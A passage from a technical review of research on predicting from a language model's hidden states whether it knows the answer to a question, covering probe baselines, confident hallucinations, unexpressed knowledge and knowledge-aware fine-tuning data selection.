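| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.005 | +0.016 | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.014 | 0.000 | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 |

Ashuach and colleagues describe the advantage on factual questions as about 5%. This seems to mean that the self-probe closes about 5% of the gap between the external probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. In the original experiment with three targets, the advantage was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and factual question set. Small neural networks gave the same result as linear probes.

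The advantage is reliable but very small. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the self-probe's lead of 0.034 closes 6.8% of the gap between the external probe and a perfect AUROC, which implies AUROCs of about 0.53 for the self-probe and 0.50 for the external probe. The same calculation for the three original targets gives self-probe AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.57 on disagreement subsets, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 on the full sets. Using each probe's best layer instead of the average raises the range on disagreement subsets to about 0.53 to 0.59. On these subsets, self-probes therefore predict which questions their own model will get right at best slightly better than chance.

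The lead also depends on what model B's hidden states contain. On the disagreement subset, a probe on model B that detects only ease will score near 0.5, but one that partly relies on model B's own knowledge will score below 0.5. The self-probe can therefore gain a lead because of information specific to model B. Since every model served as both a target and a source, the results are still good evidence that hidden states contain model-specific information, but not of how much any one model has.

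In mathematics, self-probes had no advantage even on the disagreement subsets. On MATH, they trailed the best external probe by 0.004 to 0.011. On GSM1K, external probes did better at most depths, although those subsets contain only 142 to 216 questions. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the structure of a problem determines its difficulty for all models. Alternatively, success may depend on steps the model has not yet carried out at the end of the question, so there would be little model-specific information at that point.

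For factual questions, the advantage was near zero in the early layers, became reliable 25% to 40% of the way through the model, and then grew with depth. This fits the idea that the model-specific part comes from retrieving facts, and is another reason to avoid early layers.

Much of the overall signal comes from the names and nouns in a question. When Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of these words, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance AUROC on the factual sets and 76% on MATH, but their AUROC fell to chance on GSM1K. Names and nouns can reflect both how famous a subject is in general and how familiar it is to one particular model, so this test doesn't separate the two.

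### Predicting knowledge from outside the model

Other researchers have tried to predict what a model knows without using its hidden states. In *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) took true statements from two large databases and asked language models whether each was true or false. They counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly. They then trained a linear layer on text embeddings of some of the facts to predict whether the model knew the others.

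For Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier on the model's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.61 on one database and 0.59 on the other. Classifiers on embeddings from six text embedding models scored between 0.51 and 0.81 on the first database and between 0.59 and 0.69 on the second. The best embeddings clearly outperformed the hidden states. They also work for closed models such as GPT-4o, where the best score on the first database was 0.82.

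This is weaker evidence against hidden states than it seems, because the samples contained only about 700 and 1,100 facts and the researchers tried hidden states from just three layers. The labels are also doubtful, because a model inclined to say "yes" would appear to know a fact when asked whether it was true, but not when asked whether it was false. None of the embeddings could predict the verdicts of Llama-3.3-70B, which were close to random.

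In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Given only the questions, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. The researchers concluded that models have little special information about their own correctness. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well, and the similar scores don't show whether either model had any useful information.

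They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models, and it predicted whether new answers were correct more accurately than versions trained on one model's answers. For answers from Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a version trained only on that model's answers. The combined version had about eight times as many training examples, which may account for part of the gain. Even so, the other models' graded answers could only help because much of what predicts correctness is common to all the models.

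Kazei compared hidden states with four simpler predictors that used only features of the question, such as its words, length and subject area. On equal numbers of right and wrong answers to PopQA, the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B predicted correctness 24.9 percentage points more accurately than the best of the four. The gain was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B, so model size doesn't explain the difference. Kazei points out that Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and incorrectly, a step the reports on Qwen3 do not describe.

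That explanation is plausible, but a lead over simple question features doesn't show that the signal is specific to Llama. Another language model's hidden states can reflect a subject's fame far better than word counts do. In the study by Ashuach and colleagues, another model's hidden states predicted a larger Llama's results as well as that Llama's own hidden states did. Training a probe on Qwen's hidden states to predict Llama's results would show how much of the 24.9-point lead remains over this stronger baseline.

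The same doubt applies to the centroid direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested. It outperformed text embeddings on cities and birth years, but that advantage could come from something that any good language model represents.

### What hidden states add to the output

Information specific to a model may also be available without its hidden states, from its token probabilities or the text it writes. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer* (2026), models had to say whether a conclusion followed from some premises. They answered "yes" every time, so their answers were no better than chance, but the difference between their scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. A hidden-state method that beats a model's written answers may therefore still be no better than the model's output probabilities.

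For estimates made before the model answers, the corresponding baseline is the probability distribution for the first answer token, which comes from the same pass as the question-end state. It can be misleading if answers start with words like "The", because a high probability for that word doesn't show that the model knows the fact. Seo and colleagues address this by asking for a one-word answer and using the model's confidence in it.

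Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much probes overlap with output confidence. The probes predicted a model's error in guessing the next token of a text. Adjusting for the highest probability in the output and the length of the hidden-state vector removed an average of 60.3% of the probes' correlation with that error across 14 models. In GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289.

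How much remained depended heavily on the model. Almost nothing remained in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights, although Kazei found the strongest correctness signal in a Llama model with 3 billion. The two results don't contradict each other, because predicting the next token of ordinary text is a different task from answering a factual question. But they mean the 60% figure can't simply be applied to estimates of knowledge.

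*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* uses a more thorough baseline for finished answers. It combines the answer itself, its format, the text, the prompt, and signals such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. In one of the two tasks, models had to give catalogue numbers for cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong if it included a nonexistent number. For a Qwen model, hidden states alone reached an AUROC of 0.944 in detecting wrong answers, while the number the model gave was enough to reach 0.983. Adding hidden states to the full baseline raised the AUROC only from 0.989 to 0.991.

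On multiple-choice questions, the gain from hidden states depended on how much of the answer the baseline included. For a Llama model, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 (95% interval 0.026 to 0.052) when the baseline included the model's full response, which usually contained an explanation, instead of only the chosen option's text. Hidden states still helped, but about a third of their apparent contribution was available in the visible text.

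*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* applies similar controls while a model is still reasoning. It mainly studies Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. Kirin used hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and included only responses that had not yet stated an answer. On synthetic logic questions, a probe achieved an AUROC of 0.758 in predicting whether the final answer would be correct, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of those 48 tokens.

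Most of this lead disappeared when the baseline combined token probabilities with features of the question, such as proof length. On 1,164 new questions, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.681 and hidden states had 0.683. Combining the baseline with hidden states raised the AUROC to 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline alone (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109).

Kirin then compared correct and incorrect responses to the same question, which rules out the question's difficulty as an explanation. The probe gave the correct response the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. However, a classifier based on the words in the prompt and the first 48 tokens reached 75%. The probe's success also came almost entirely from pairs in which the incorrect response would state its answer first, so it may have detected that the model was about to answer too soon. On GSM8K and on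 another version of the model, the results for such pairs were too uncertain to show an effect.

This kind of comparison isn't possible for an estimate made at the end of the question, because all responses to a question share the same question-end state. The nearest equivalent is the disagreement subset, which compares two models rather than two responses to one question.

### Which controls to run, and in what order

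It makes sense to start with the controls that are easiest to run, since a poor result may make the others unnecessary. Every baseline should use the same labels and held-out questions as the estimate, and preferably the same kind of classifier.

| Compare the estimate with | If it does no better | If it does better |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Topic, template, length and popularity | It may reflect only the mix of questions | These features don't fully explain it |
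| 2. A classifier based on the question's words, then one based on a text embedding | Hidden states are unnecessary for similar questions | It uses something that the text classifiers miss, which may still be general difficulty |
| 3. The model's output probabilities | The output is a simpler substitute | Hidden states may be worth using, alone or with the output |
| 4. Another model's hidden states, on all questions | The two models may just know many of the same things | The signal may be specific to the model, or its hidden states may represent questions better |
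| 5. Another model's hidden states, on the disagreement subset | There is no evidence of a model-specific signal | At least one of the models has a model-specific signal |

If the first model's hidden states do better in the fourth comparison, it helps to test whether they also predict the other model's success better than that model's own hidden states do. If so, they are probably just better representations of the question. When the estimate is made after the model has started writing, the visible text should be another baseline, ideally tested on correct and incorrect responses to the same question.

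An estimate that fails the last two comparisons can still be useful. If the aim is only to flag questions that a model will probably get wrong, it doesn't matter whether other models would get them wrong too. The difference matters more when choosing between models of similar ability or checking what one model has learned from further training, because a measure of how easy a question is in general would hardly change from one model to the other, or after the training.

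The third comparison should also include a classifier that combines hidden states with output probabilities, because two predictors with equal scores may make different mistakes. Kirin at first compressed the hidden states and the simpler features together. The simpler features received almost no weight because there were only a handful of them alongside 24,576 hidden-state numbers, and the combined probe scored the same as hidden states alone. Compressing only the hidden states and adding the other features afterwards fixed the problem.

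The disagreement test needs far more questions than the others. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, an AUROC near 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.11 on 100 questions and 0.025 on 2,000. Comparing two probes on the same questions is somewhat more precise because some of the errors cancel out, but the leads that Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions were mostly between 0.015 and 0.034. If two models agree on 80% of questions, finding 2,000 disputed ones requires asking both models roughly 10,000 questions. With only a few hundred test questions, failing to find a lead is weak evidence that none exists.

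## Wrong verdicts: confident errors and unspoken knowledge

An estimate that passes every control can still be wrong about particular questions. It may label a question known when the model will confidently get it wrong, often because the model has a strong but mistaken association with the subject. It may also label a question unknown when the model encodes the answer but rarely gives it. That label is correct if "known" means that the model answers reliably, but it will mislead anyone who takes "unknown" to mean that the model lacks the fact.

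### Strong but wrong associations

A model asked to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" may write "Chicago". The answer is Honolulu, but a lot of text mentions Obama and Chicago together. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that a model recalls such an error the same way it recalls a fact. They contrast this with a case where a model has learned nothing about a "Brenda Johnston" but names Portland as her birthplace.

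To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 unfinished sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they stopped the last token from attending to the person's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − [H(P) + H(Q)]/2

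P and Q are the probability distributions with and without access to the name, and H is the entropy. The divergence is zero if hiding the name doesn't change the distribution, and reaches its maximum of ln 2 (about 0.69) if the two distributions share no tokens.

A wrong answer counts as an associated hallucination if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated hallucination otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated. For Mistral, the share was 14%. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Many correct answers must also fall below this average, so some "unassociated" errors may depend on the name about as much as an ordinary correct answer does.

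### Why these errors look like knowledge

When a model recalls a fact about a person, the early layers add information to the hidden states at the name, attention in the middle layers carries it to the last token, and the upper layers turn it into an answer. Cheang and colleagues disrupted each step in turn. All three steps mattered about as much for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, and much less for unassociated hallucinations. The attention result follows from how they defined the groups, so the other two results are better evidence.

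The prompts stop where the answer should begin, so the last token's hidden state is the question-end state. In correct answers and associated hallucinations, this state receives a lot of information about the person named in the prompt, and the states spread out. At layer 25 of Llama, the average cosine similarity within each of these groups was about 0.2. In unassociated hallucinations, the state receives little information from the name, so the states mostly reflect the sentence template and are more alike, with an average similarity of about 0.5.

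The silhouette score, which is near 0 for overlapping groups and near 1 for well-separated ones, was 0.40 for correct answers and unassociated hallucinations, but 0.002 for correct answers and associated hallucinations. The 0.40 score may partly depend on having only four templates, since more varied wording would probably loosen the cluster of unassociated hallucinations.

The table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers for Llama, measured by AUROC.

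| Signal | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Question-end state, last layer | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement between five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

For Mistral, the question-end state scored 0.92 and 0.63. Popularity alone did nearly as well as the hidden states on unassociated errors, so much of the hidden states' success there may come from recognising famous people. The low score for agreement between samples means models tend to repeat associated errors.

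Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. An AUROC of 0.69 is clearly above chance, so the overlap is not complete. But the probe that reached it learned from 1,000 associated hallucinations, while a reference set with 25 unknown questions would contain about four.

### How the mix of errors affects the score

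No choice of centroids can separate groups that occupy the same region. Labelling associated errors correctly doesn't help much either. If they make up 16% of the unknown group and their hidden states are centred on the known centroid, they shift the unknown centroid 16% of the way towards it, just as mislabelled questions would.

An average score can hide this problem. If *w* is the share of errors that are associated, the overall AUROC of a fixed score is

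AUROC = w · AUROC(associated) + (1 − w) · AUROC(unassociated)

The last column below applies this to Llama's question-end state. Its figures are optimistic because the two AUROCs come from separate probes, each trained on one kind of error.

| Questions | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors | Associated share of errors | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular people | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% | 0.93 |
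| All | 29% | 11% | 60% | 16% | 0.89 |
| Most popular people | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% | 0.86 |

An estimate looks good when tested on a collection full of obscure names, because nearly all the errors are easy to detect. People probably ask more often about well-known subjects, where a larger share of errors are associated errors, which are harder to detect.

The effect on individual verdicts is larger than these averages suggest. Suppose a cut-off labels 85% of correctly answered questions and 15% of unassociated errors as known, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.93. If associated errors look exactly like correct answers, it also labels 85% of them as known. Across all of Llama's questions, only 56% of the "known" labels would be right, and associated errors would account for about half of the wrong ones. A stricter cut-off would remove unassociated errors but keep correct answers and associated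 errors in the same proportion, so the share of "known" labels that are right could never exceed 3,506/(3,506 + 1,406), or 71%.

A fine-tuning experiment suggests that this assumption is roughly correct. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep answering those it got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations, 28% of those that had led to associated ones, and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly. It therefore treated associated hallucinations much like correct answers.

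The study covers four kinds of fact about people and two fairly small models, so the proportions may differ for other facts or models. In any collection, the "known" verdicts on popular subjects are worth checking separately, because a single overall score gives little information about them.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Models sometimes give a wrong answer even though they encode the right one. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates these errors from errors of ignorance and finds them across models and datasets. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) shows that models can give a wrong answer with high certainty despite having the correct knowledge. Gemma's answer of "BMW" to the Volvo B58 question seems to be an example, since the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

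Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge by how well a score ranks possible answers to one question. If A is the set of correct answers, W the set of plausible wrong ones and S the score, then

K = (number of pairs (a, w) with S(a) > S(w)) / (|A| · |W|)

where a is in A and w is in W. K is 1 if every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and about 0.5 for random scores. It resembles an AUROC calculated within a single question.

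The Volvo question had two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking answers by Gemma's probability of generating them got three pairs right, because "Volvo" ranked above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ranked above none. Ranking them by the probability Gemma gave to "correct" when asked whether each answer was correct got five pairs right, and the probe got all eight.

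Gekhman and colleagues call knowledge hidden if some score based on a model's internal states has a higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities. They tested this on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. Their probe of the internal states beat all three output scores for every combination of three models and four kinds of question. Its average K was 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best output score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B but only 14% for Llama-3-8B, mainly because Llama was better at judging proposed answers when asked.

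On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers added the correct answer by hand, and on 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, even though the model had never generated it. The share was 7.2% when they also required that no other correct answer had been sampled and that the model gave the added answer a probability below 1%. That is about one in eight of the questions the models never got right. Chance can't explain this, because the questions about spouses had more than 200 different candidate answers each, and a random ranking would put the correct one first less than 1% of the time.

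The probe was much less useful for improving answers. Choosing the sample it ranked highest out of the 1,000 raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, but someone would have to know the correct answer already to add it.

These results provide little direct evidence about an estimate made from the question alone, since the hidden state at the end of the question cannot rank candidate answers. That state might still differ between questions whose answer the model knows but doesn't give and questions whose answer it doesn't know. One test is to check, among the questions a model never got right, whether those with a perfect probe ranking lie closer to the centroid of known questions. This study's data would provide roughly 120 such questions per model.

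If questions the model gets confidently wrong lie closer to the known cluster, the estimate will label some of them known. Similarly, Gottesman and Geva's knowledge scores stayed high after fine-tuning made a model worse at answering.

### Does the probe learn the answers itself?

A probe trained on labelled answers might learn the task from its labels instead of revealing what the model encodes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a standard check, which is to train the probe on random labels as well and compare its accuracy on the two tasks. The model can't have encoded the random labels, so the probe has to learn them itself. If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, its accuracy mostly reflects its own capacity to memorise.

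The check is imperfect because success on random labels depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when a random language model replaced the trained one.

Memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the Inside-Out results, because Gekhman and colleagues removed factual overlap between training and test questions. For example, if a training question asked who a person married, that person could not be the answer to a test question. A linear probe trained on 2,000 other facts could not learn from them who made the Volvo B58. Halving the training set hardly changed the probe's performance, which also suggests that it was not memorising facts.

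The probe could instead have learned to recognise questions the model knows. In an ordinary training set, most correct answers belong to known questions and most wrong ones to unknown questions, so a probe can do well without judging the answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained only on questions the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature. They did not test whether this made a difference. Their measure also protects against this shortcut, because it only compares answers to the same question.

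Differences between the answers themselves can still affect the score. A probe can raise K by ruling out implausible candidates without using knowledge of the fact, so the perfect rankings are better evidence than the average. Wording may have contributed even to the perfect rankings. The probe's wrong training examples were sampled at a temperature of 2, which often produces odd text, while the correct answers that the researchers added by hand were clean database entries. Training a classifier on the candidate answers alone would show how much wording matters.

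*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer* reports that ten features of the visible text matched or beat hidden-state probes when models generated their own answers. The study also includes a task designed to remove such textual cues, in which the model judges a proposed final position for an ant moving around a grid. The wrong positions were the right positions from other questions, so the proposed position alone gave an AUROC of 0.500. On short paths, a probe reached 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's own preference between "yes" and "no". On paths too long for the model to follow, the figures were 0.58 and 0.54. So even after controlling for the text, the hidden states held some information that the model didn't express, at least when it could partly work out the answer.

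When an estimate is based on the question alone, the equivalent danger is that the classifier learns which questions are hard. Kazei gives the example of a collection of easy questions and questions about events after the model's training data ends. A classifier could then predict whether the model will succeed by checking whether a question mentions 2025. Adding obscure questions about earlier events makes the date a less reliable predictor, because the model will get many of those wrong too.

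### Knowing the right option and choosing another

Multiple-choice questions let researchers compare what a model encodes with what it chooses at the same point in the text. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained two linear probes on the hidden state just before the model names an option. They trained the knowledge probe to predict the correct option and the prediction probe to predict the option the model would choose. The prediction probe was often more than 90% accurate. The table compares the knowledge probe with the models' own answers.

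| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy | Probe's gain in points | Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy | Probe's gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.0% | +0.2 | 90.9% | 0.0 |
| MMLU, science subjects | 54.7% | +0.2 | 65.2% | +0.2 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 32.6% | +4.1 | 47.8% | +2.5 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 56.7% | +19.6 | 58.8% | +21.3 |
| BBQ (stereotypes about age) | 59.9% | +29.3 | 83.2% | +9.3 |

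On ordinary knowledge questions, the probe found almost nothing beyond what the models' answers already showed. The large gains came from TruthfulQA and BBQ, where a probe can learn from its labels which kind of option tends to be right. In BBQ, the correct option is "undetermined" about half the time. Llama chose it in only 13–27% of cases, while the knowledge probes chose it in 38–51%. Park and colleagues suggest that a bias toward definite answers leads models to override what they encode. But a probe could also have learned from its labels to favour "undetermined".

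The wording of TruthfulQA's options is a similar problem. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The knowledge probes reached 76.3% for Llama and 80.1% for Qwen. Park and colleagues sampled four options per question, so the two tests are not identical, but wording alone might achieve similar scores. The same doubt applies to the direction that Armstrong and colleagues averaged from TruthfulQA questions.

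In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the benchmark's creators responded with a version that has two options of similar length and format. This reduced the problem but didn't remove it. According to *Judging by the Cover*, a classifier using six surface features, such as word count and the number of negations, can still distinguish true answers from false ones without using the question.

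Park and colleagues also found that the two probes' directions differed more on benchmarks where the probes disagreed more. The rank correlation was 0.98 for Llama and 0.62 for Qwen, though the Qwen result was not statistically significant. Much of this is expected, because when a model answers nearly every question correctly, the two probes train on nearly the same labels and will find similar directions.

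Changing the hidden states gives better evidence. The researchers shifted them so that the prediction probe's scores followed the knowledge probe's, which raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%. A version of this method for Qwen's free-form answers, where there are no options to compare, raised accuracy from 41.7% to 44.2%. The signal can therefore affect the model's answers, although a general shift towards more cautious answers could also have produced the small free-form gain.

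The hidden states in these experiments come after the model has processed every option, so an estimate made from a question without options would miss most of this signal. When the options are in the prompt, the state at the end of the question can reflect both the correct option and the one the model will choose. If a reference set is labelled by whether the model answered correctly, its labels record whether those two options match, which is not what either probe predicts.

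### Giving the model the first token

Researchers can also look for unspoken knowledge without training a probe, which avoids the objection about labels. *On the Tip of the Tongue* gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On three sets of English questions, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors where the correct answer had at least two tokens. Giving the models a random first token lowered accuracy.

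The correct token also reveals part of the answer. A model that doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics could guess "Paris" from the letter P. As a control, the researchers compared each correct first token with a wrong one that fitted the same type of answer and was about as probable. The correct and wrong tokens changed the model's answer at similar rates. The models continued the correct token more confidently in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. They therefore recognised some correct beginnings, but the share of corrected errors overstates how much they knew.

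Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems accessible only through hidden states may just need the right context. In their tests, models were worse at answering reversed questions than direct ones, but no worse at recognising the answers to reversed questions among several options. An "unknown" label may therefore apply only to the wording and format the tester used.

In the first-token experiments, the entropy of the first answer token predicted whether a model's unaided answer would be correct, with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.85 on the English questions. Entropy can be measured without knowing the correct answer, so a high value can warn of an error before the model answers. The model's ranking of the correct first token also indicated which errors were recoverable, but using this ranking requires knowing the correct answer. The hint fixed about two thirds of errors when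 that token was the model's second to fifth choice, and less than a third when it ranked below the top thousand.

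## Using the estimate for fine-tuning, retrieval and abstention

Researchers disagree about how to use a validated estimate in fine-tuning. Some train the model mainly on questions it can't answer, while others remove anything the model doesn't already know from the training data.

### Training on what the model does not know

Writing and checking answers is expensive, and it is partly wasted if the model already gives those answers. KA2L (Knowledge-Aware Active Learning), the method developed by Yin and colleagues, uses hidden states to decide which questions are worth answering:

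1. Sample several answers to each of about 10,000 questions, and label the questions known or unknown by semantic entropy.
2. Train a small neural network to predict these labels from the question-end state.
3. Apply it to a larger pool of unanswered questions, and keep the ones it classifies as unknown.
4. If there are too few, train a decoder that turns their hidden states into new, similar questions.
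5. Write answers to the selected questions and fine-tune the model on them.

The researchers tried this on nine open models. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of general questions and one of medical exam questions. ROUGE-L measures how closely an answer's wording matches that of the accepted answer, with a maximum of 100.

| Training questions | NQ-Open | MedMCQA | TriviaQA |
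|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 known | 32.6 | 23.4 | 43.2 |
| 5,000 picked at random from the mixture | 38.5 | 26.7 | 45.3 |
| 5,000 unknown | 45.0 | 30.0 | 49.2 |
| 10,000 in a mixture, half of them known | 45.2 | 30.1 | 49.8 |
| 10,000 unknown | 58.8 | 36.6 | 63.4 |

Training on 5,000 unknown questions worked almost as well as training on the mixture of 10,000. Yin and colleagues conclude that KA2L saves about half of the annotation and computing costs, but that figure depends on the mixture, which they designed so that the model already knew half of the questions. If a model knew only 20% of a collection, leaving out the known questions would save about 20%. The comparison with random selection is better evidence for the method, because both sets contain 5,000 questions.

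The scores don't measure how many facts the models learned. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 5.7 on TriviaQA, although the similar Llama 3 8B got about 70% of trivia questions right in tests by Liu and colleagues. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from learning to give short answers. Training on 10,000 unknown questions instead of 5,000 also raised scores on the two general sets by about 14 points, which is surprisingly large because learning one trivia answer rarely helps with another. Overlap between the additional training questions and the test questions is one possible explanation worth checking.

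KA2L relies on entropy labels, so it also leaves out questions that the model consistently gets wrong, even though correct answers to them would be especially useful.

The decoded questions added little. They raised ROUGE-L in 21 of 27 combinations of model and question set, but by more than two points in only three. Training the decoder took about 20 GPU hours, compared with 5 for the classifier. The decoder also changes the meaning of questions. It turned one about the player with the most Champions League titles into one about trophies in the 2018 European Cup. The new question needs its own answer, and the model might already know it.

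Park (2025), in *Does This Look Familiar to You?*, follows the same policy but measures familiarity differently. His method, KAMIR, lets the model continue a text and takes the hidden state at the last generated token in every layer. It then calculates the cosine similarity between each layer's state and the final layer's:

S(ℓ) = h(ℓ) · h(final) / (‖h(ℓ)‖ ‖h(final)‖)

A small classifier uses this list of similarities to label texts as familiar or unfamiliar. Park trained it on documents about well-known events, people and companies from before the model's release, and on documents about events, films and scientific papers from afterwards.

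The results for Qwen3-4B-Base were mixed. On the reading test SQuAD, the model scored 78.4 after training on unfamiliar examples, 71.3 after training on random ones and 62.9 after training on familiar ones. On Korean medical questions, random examples did slightly better than unfamiliar ones. On school science questions, every fine-tuned version did worse than the original model. For news summaries from CNN/DailyMail, a GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the model trained on random examples in 51% of comparisons and the one trained on unfamiliar examples in 8%.

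The gain on SQuAD is weak evidence that KAMIR finds gaps in knowledge, because SQuAD supplies a passage containing the answer. The classifier may also have learned to recognise recent dates or scientific writing instead of unfamiliarity.

### Keeping training answers within what the model knows

The opposite policy comes from the concern that imitating training answers with details the model doesn't know may teach it to produce plausible details whether or not it knows them. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues had already linked fine-tuning on unknown facts to more hallucinations. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of preventing this.

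Their most effective method, Recall Rewrite, breaks each training answer into individual claims. Another language model writes five questions about each factual claim, and the model to be trained answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get one that contradicts it. The other language model then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

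Becker and colleagues tested whether unknown claims cause the problem by varying the share of known claims in the training answers for Qwen3-4B. They used the same prompts in all three versions, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals in each. They then asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | Correct share of claims | Number of correct claims |
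|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

Each model's training data contained the same number of refusals, but only the model trained entirely on known claims refused often. Replacing half of the known claims with unknown ones removed nearly all the benefit. This suggests a few refusals have little effect if the other training answers still require the model to guess.

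Training only on known claims improved accuracy, but the resulting model produced the fewest correct claims in total. Some of the improvement must come from refusing to write about obscure people, whose biographies contain the most errors. Becker and colleagues therefore describe the effect as a more conservative policy rather than better knowledge.

KA2L is meant to add facts to a model, whereas Recall Rewrite is meant to teach it how to respond without adding any. Becker and colleagues recommend retrieval or further pre-training for new facts. KA2L's evaluation only compares answers with accepted ones, so it can't show whether the training also made the model make up more answers elsewhere. Anyone who fine-tunes on unknown questions should test both accuracy on those questions and how often the model makes up answers elsewhere.

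Dividing questions into only two groups also hides which ones are easiest to teach. In the experiment with medical codes, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi sampled 50 answers per term before training. If at least one was correct, the model learned the code after an average of 2.9 rounds, compared with 11.4 for the other terms. After twenty rounds, it had learned 98.4% of the terms with at least one correct sample and 69.7% of the others. With a limited training budget, it may therefore be better to train on questions the model sometimes answers correctly than on ones it never does.

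Known questions can be useful in the training data too. In a second set of codes, for genes, the model was more likely to lose a code it had originally known if that code was missing from the training data. This result is based on only 43 codes.

### Coverage and difficulty

Choosing examples one at a time can leave out whole parts of a collection. In *Rethinking Data Selection* (November 2026), Pandia, Misra and Ettinger compared random selection with five measures of difficulty, such as how low a probability the model assigns to a text. They fine-tuned two models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, and random selection often did as well as the difficulty measures or better.

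The researchers attribute this to coverage. They clustered the hidden states of the training examples with k-means and compared each cluster's share of the selected examples with its share of the full set. Accuracy after training was lower when the difference was larger, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. But these correlations combine selections of different sizes, from 1% to 75% of the data. Larger selections resemble the full set more closely and provide more training examples, so size alone could produce a negative correlation.

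A method designed to maximise coverage gives more direct evidence. It makes as many clusters as there are examples to select, then takes one example at random from each. On the three question sets, it did about as well as random selection. Pandia and colleagues also tried it on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a varied collection of instructions. With 5% of the examples, it reached 62.6% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 61.2% for random selection and 62.2% for the full set. On programming, it did worse than random selection with 5% of the examples (31.8% against 36.5%) but better with 25% (40.2% against 37.5%).

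These results don't directly contradict KA2L, because a text can be difficult for reasons other than missing knowledge. Yin and colleagues also tested a diversity method, Coreset, which beat random selection by less than two points and did worse than selecting unknown questions. However, Coreset repeatedly picks the example farthest from those already chosen, so it favours outliers over a representative selection.

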